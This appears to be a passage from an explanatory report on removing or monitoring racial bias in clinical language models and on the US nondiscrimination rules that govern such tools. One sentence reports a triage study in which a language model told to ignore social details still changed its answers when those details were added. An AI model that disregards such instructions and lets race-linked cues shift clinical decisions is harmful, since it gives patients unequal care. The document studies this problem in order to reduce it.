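Deleting a word makes sense when it carries no clinical signal for the decision, such as "kosher" in a model that predicts survival. Deletion works poorly for removing racial information in general. After the fifty most revealing words were deleted from the Boston notes, a model could still predict race with an AUC of 0.73. Deletion can also do harm when the word is clinically useful, such as "sickle" in a model for sickle cell crisis.

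Rewriting keeps the fact and changes the tone, for example by replacing "insists the pain is 10/10" with "reports pain of 10/10". The new wording can change the medical meaning, as when "poor effort" becomes "discomfort". Rewriting also can't correct unequal standards for using a word. If staff are quicker to call Black patients "noncompliant" for missing doses, notes reworded to say "missed doses" will still exaggerate how often Black patients miss them compared with White patients. Pharmacy records would correct this, because they also cover the patients whom staff never labelled.

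Telling a language model to ignore race is easy but unreliable. In Aljohani and colleagues' triage test, a model told to ignore social details still often changed its answer when the researchers added one.

Developers can instead train a model to hide race. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict race from the first network's internal numbers. The first network learns its clinical task while making the adversary fail, by minimising:

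clinical error − λ × adversary's error

A larger λ hides race more thoroughly but gives less weight to the clinical task. Hiding race conflicts with predicting an illness accurately whenever the illness is more common in one group. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, 44% of Black patients and 29% of White patients had high blood pressure. A yes-or-no prediction of high blood pressure that carried no information about race would have to be "yes" equally often in both groups. If it were "yes" for 44% of each, it would be wrong for at least 15% of White patients. At any other rate, the error rates in the two groups would still add up to at least 15 percentage points.

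This fits the experiments in *On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes*, where hiding race even partly made the representations much less clinically useful. If an adversary fails to detect race, that doesn't prove race is gone, since a stronger classifier may still detect it. Removing individual features linked to race from inside a language model left most of the effect of race in place.

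A fairness constraint instead leaves the information about race in place and penalises the model during training for making more errors in one group. A common version, equalized odds, requires the model to find the same share of patients who need help in each group, and to wrongly flag the same share of those who don't. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* describes a test of such a penalty on models that process clinical notes. The penalty substantially narrowed the gaps between groups for some models, mostly those with large gaps to begin with, but made others less accurate or unstable. Gaps also remained between smaller groups defined by race, sex and age together. The models' task seems to have been to identify patients' race from their notes, so the results may not apply to diagnosis or treatment.

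Equalized odds can also conflict with giving a score the same meaning for everyone. Suppose that a model gives each patient either a 20% or an 80% chance of needing help, and that these probabilities are correct for both races. Out of 100 White patients, 50 have the higher score, and out of 100 Black patients, 25 do. The hospital helps everyone with the higher score:

White patients: 40 of the 50 who need help receive it (80%)

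Black patients: 20 of the 35 who need help receive it (57%)

To equalise these percentages, the hospital would have to help some Black patients with the lower score or withhold help from some White patients with the higher one. That might be right, for instance if the lower scores come from incomplete records. But the unequal percentages don't show that the model is biased, because here they come from a score that is equally accurate for both groups. For the same reason, the admission models' lower detection rate for Black patients doesn't by itself prove bias.

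### Keeping the word and watching the results

If a word predicts need equally well in each group, the best option is usually to leave it in the model and check the model's results. The most useful check, which Obermeyer and colleagues used, is to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score turn out to be.

The check can be slow. Suppose that among patients with a certain score, 12% of Black patients and 10% of White patients need urgent care, and that one patient in ten is Black. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the hospital needs about 2,300 Black patients with that score. If it sees 100 such patients a month, the check takes nearly two years. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, although an average across hospitals can hide a problem at one of them.

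Doctors' judgement is a weak substitute for monitoring. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined, but they corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of active chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

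### What does US law require?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new regulations under it in 2024, including a section on "Patient Care Decision Support Tools" (45 CFR 92.210, on GovInfo). *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says these tools include both software and paper flowcharts for triage. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the section as a duty to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using such tools.

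Section 92.210 bans discrimination through any decision support tool. Since May 2025, it has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Words in nursing notes such as "husband" and "difficult" don't measure race, so a hospital probably has no duty to search for them, although the ban still applies if their use leads to discrimination. The duty therefore covers a cancer model that openly includes race more clearly than a model that infers race from nursing notes. A hospital that removed the race field to simplify compliance could make its model harder to audit without making it fairer.

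In June, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down part of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but that the core protections remained in effect. The court's declaration, reproduced in the Federal Register (2026), concerns gender identity, so section 92.210 appears to have survived.

The other change probably matters more for proxies. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and HHS's regulations had long covered disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one racial group more without good reason. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends that coverage. A model that lowers the priority of everyone whose notes contain "noncompliant" is a typical case of disparate impact, because it applies the same rule to all patients and no one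 has to intend the result. It is unclear how far the change limits section 92.210, because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI but has its own regulations.

Hospitals can set stricter terms for themselves. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives health system leaders a checklist to use before buying a model, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race as an input. For example, a contract could require the vendor to disclose what the model was trained to predict and to let the hospital compare the later health of patients of different races who received the same score. Both terms would help uncover the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found, even in a model that doesn't use race as an input.
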